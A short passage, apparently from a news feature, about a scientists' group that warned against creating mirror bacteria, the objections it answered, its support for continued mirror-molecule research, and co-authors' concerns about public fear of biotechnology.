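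The group anticipated several objections and explained in its article why laboratory safeguards could fail, why new drugs could not protect whole ecosystems, and why nobody needs mirror bacteria to make mirror drugs. The group also said plainly that most research on mirror molecules should continue, but nine months later Zhu still felt the need to defend that research in *Nature*. Drew Endy, another co-author at Stanford, expected some critics to call the group chicken. He also worried that the report would add to people's fear of biotechnology and wanted scientists to discuss that fear openly with the public.
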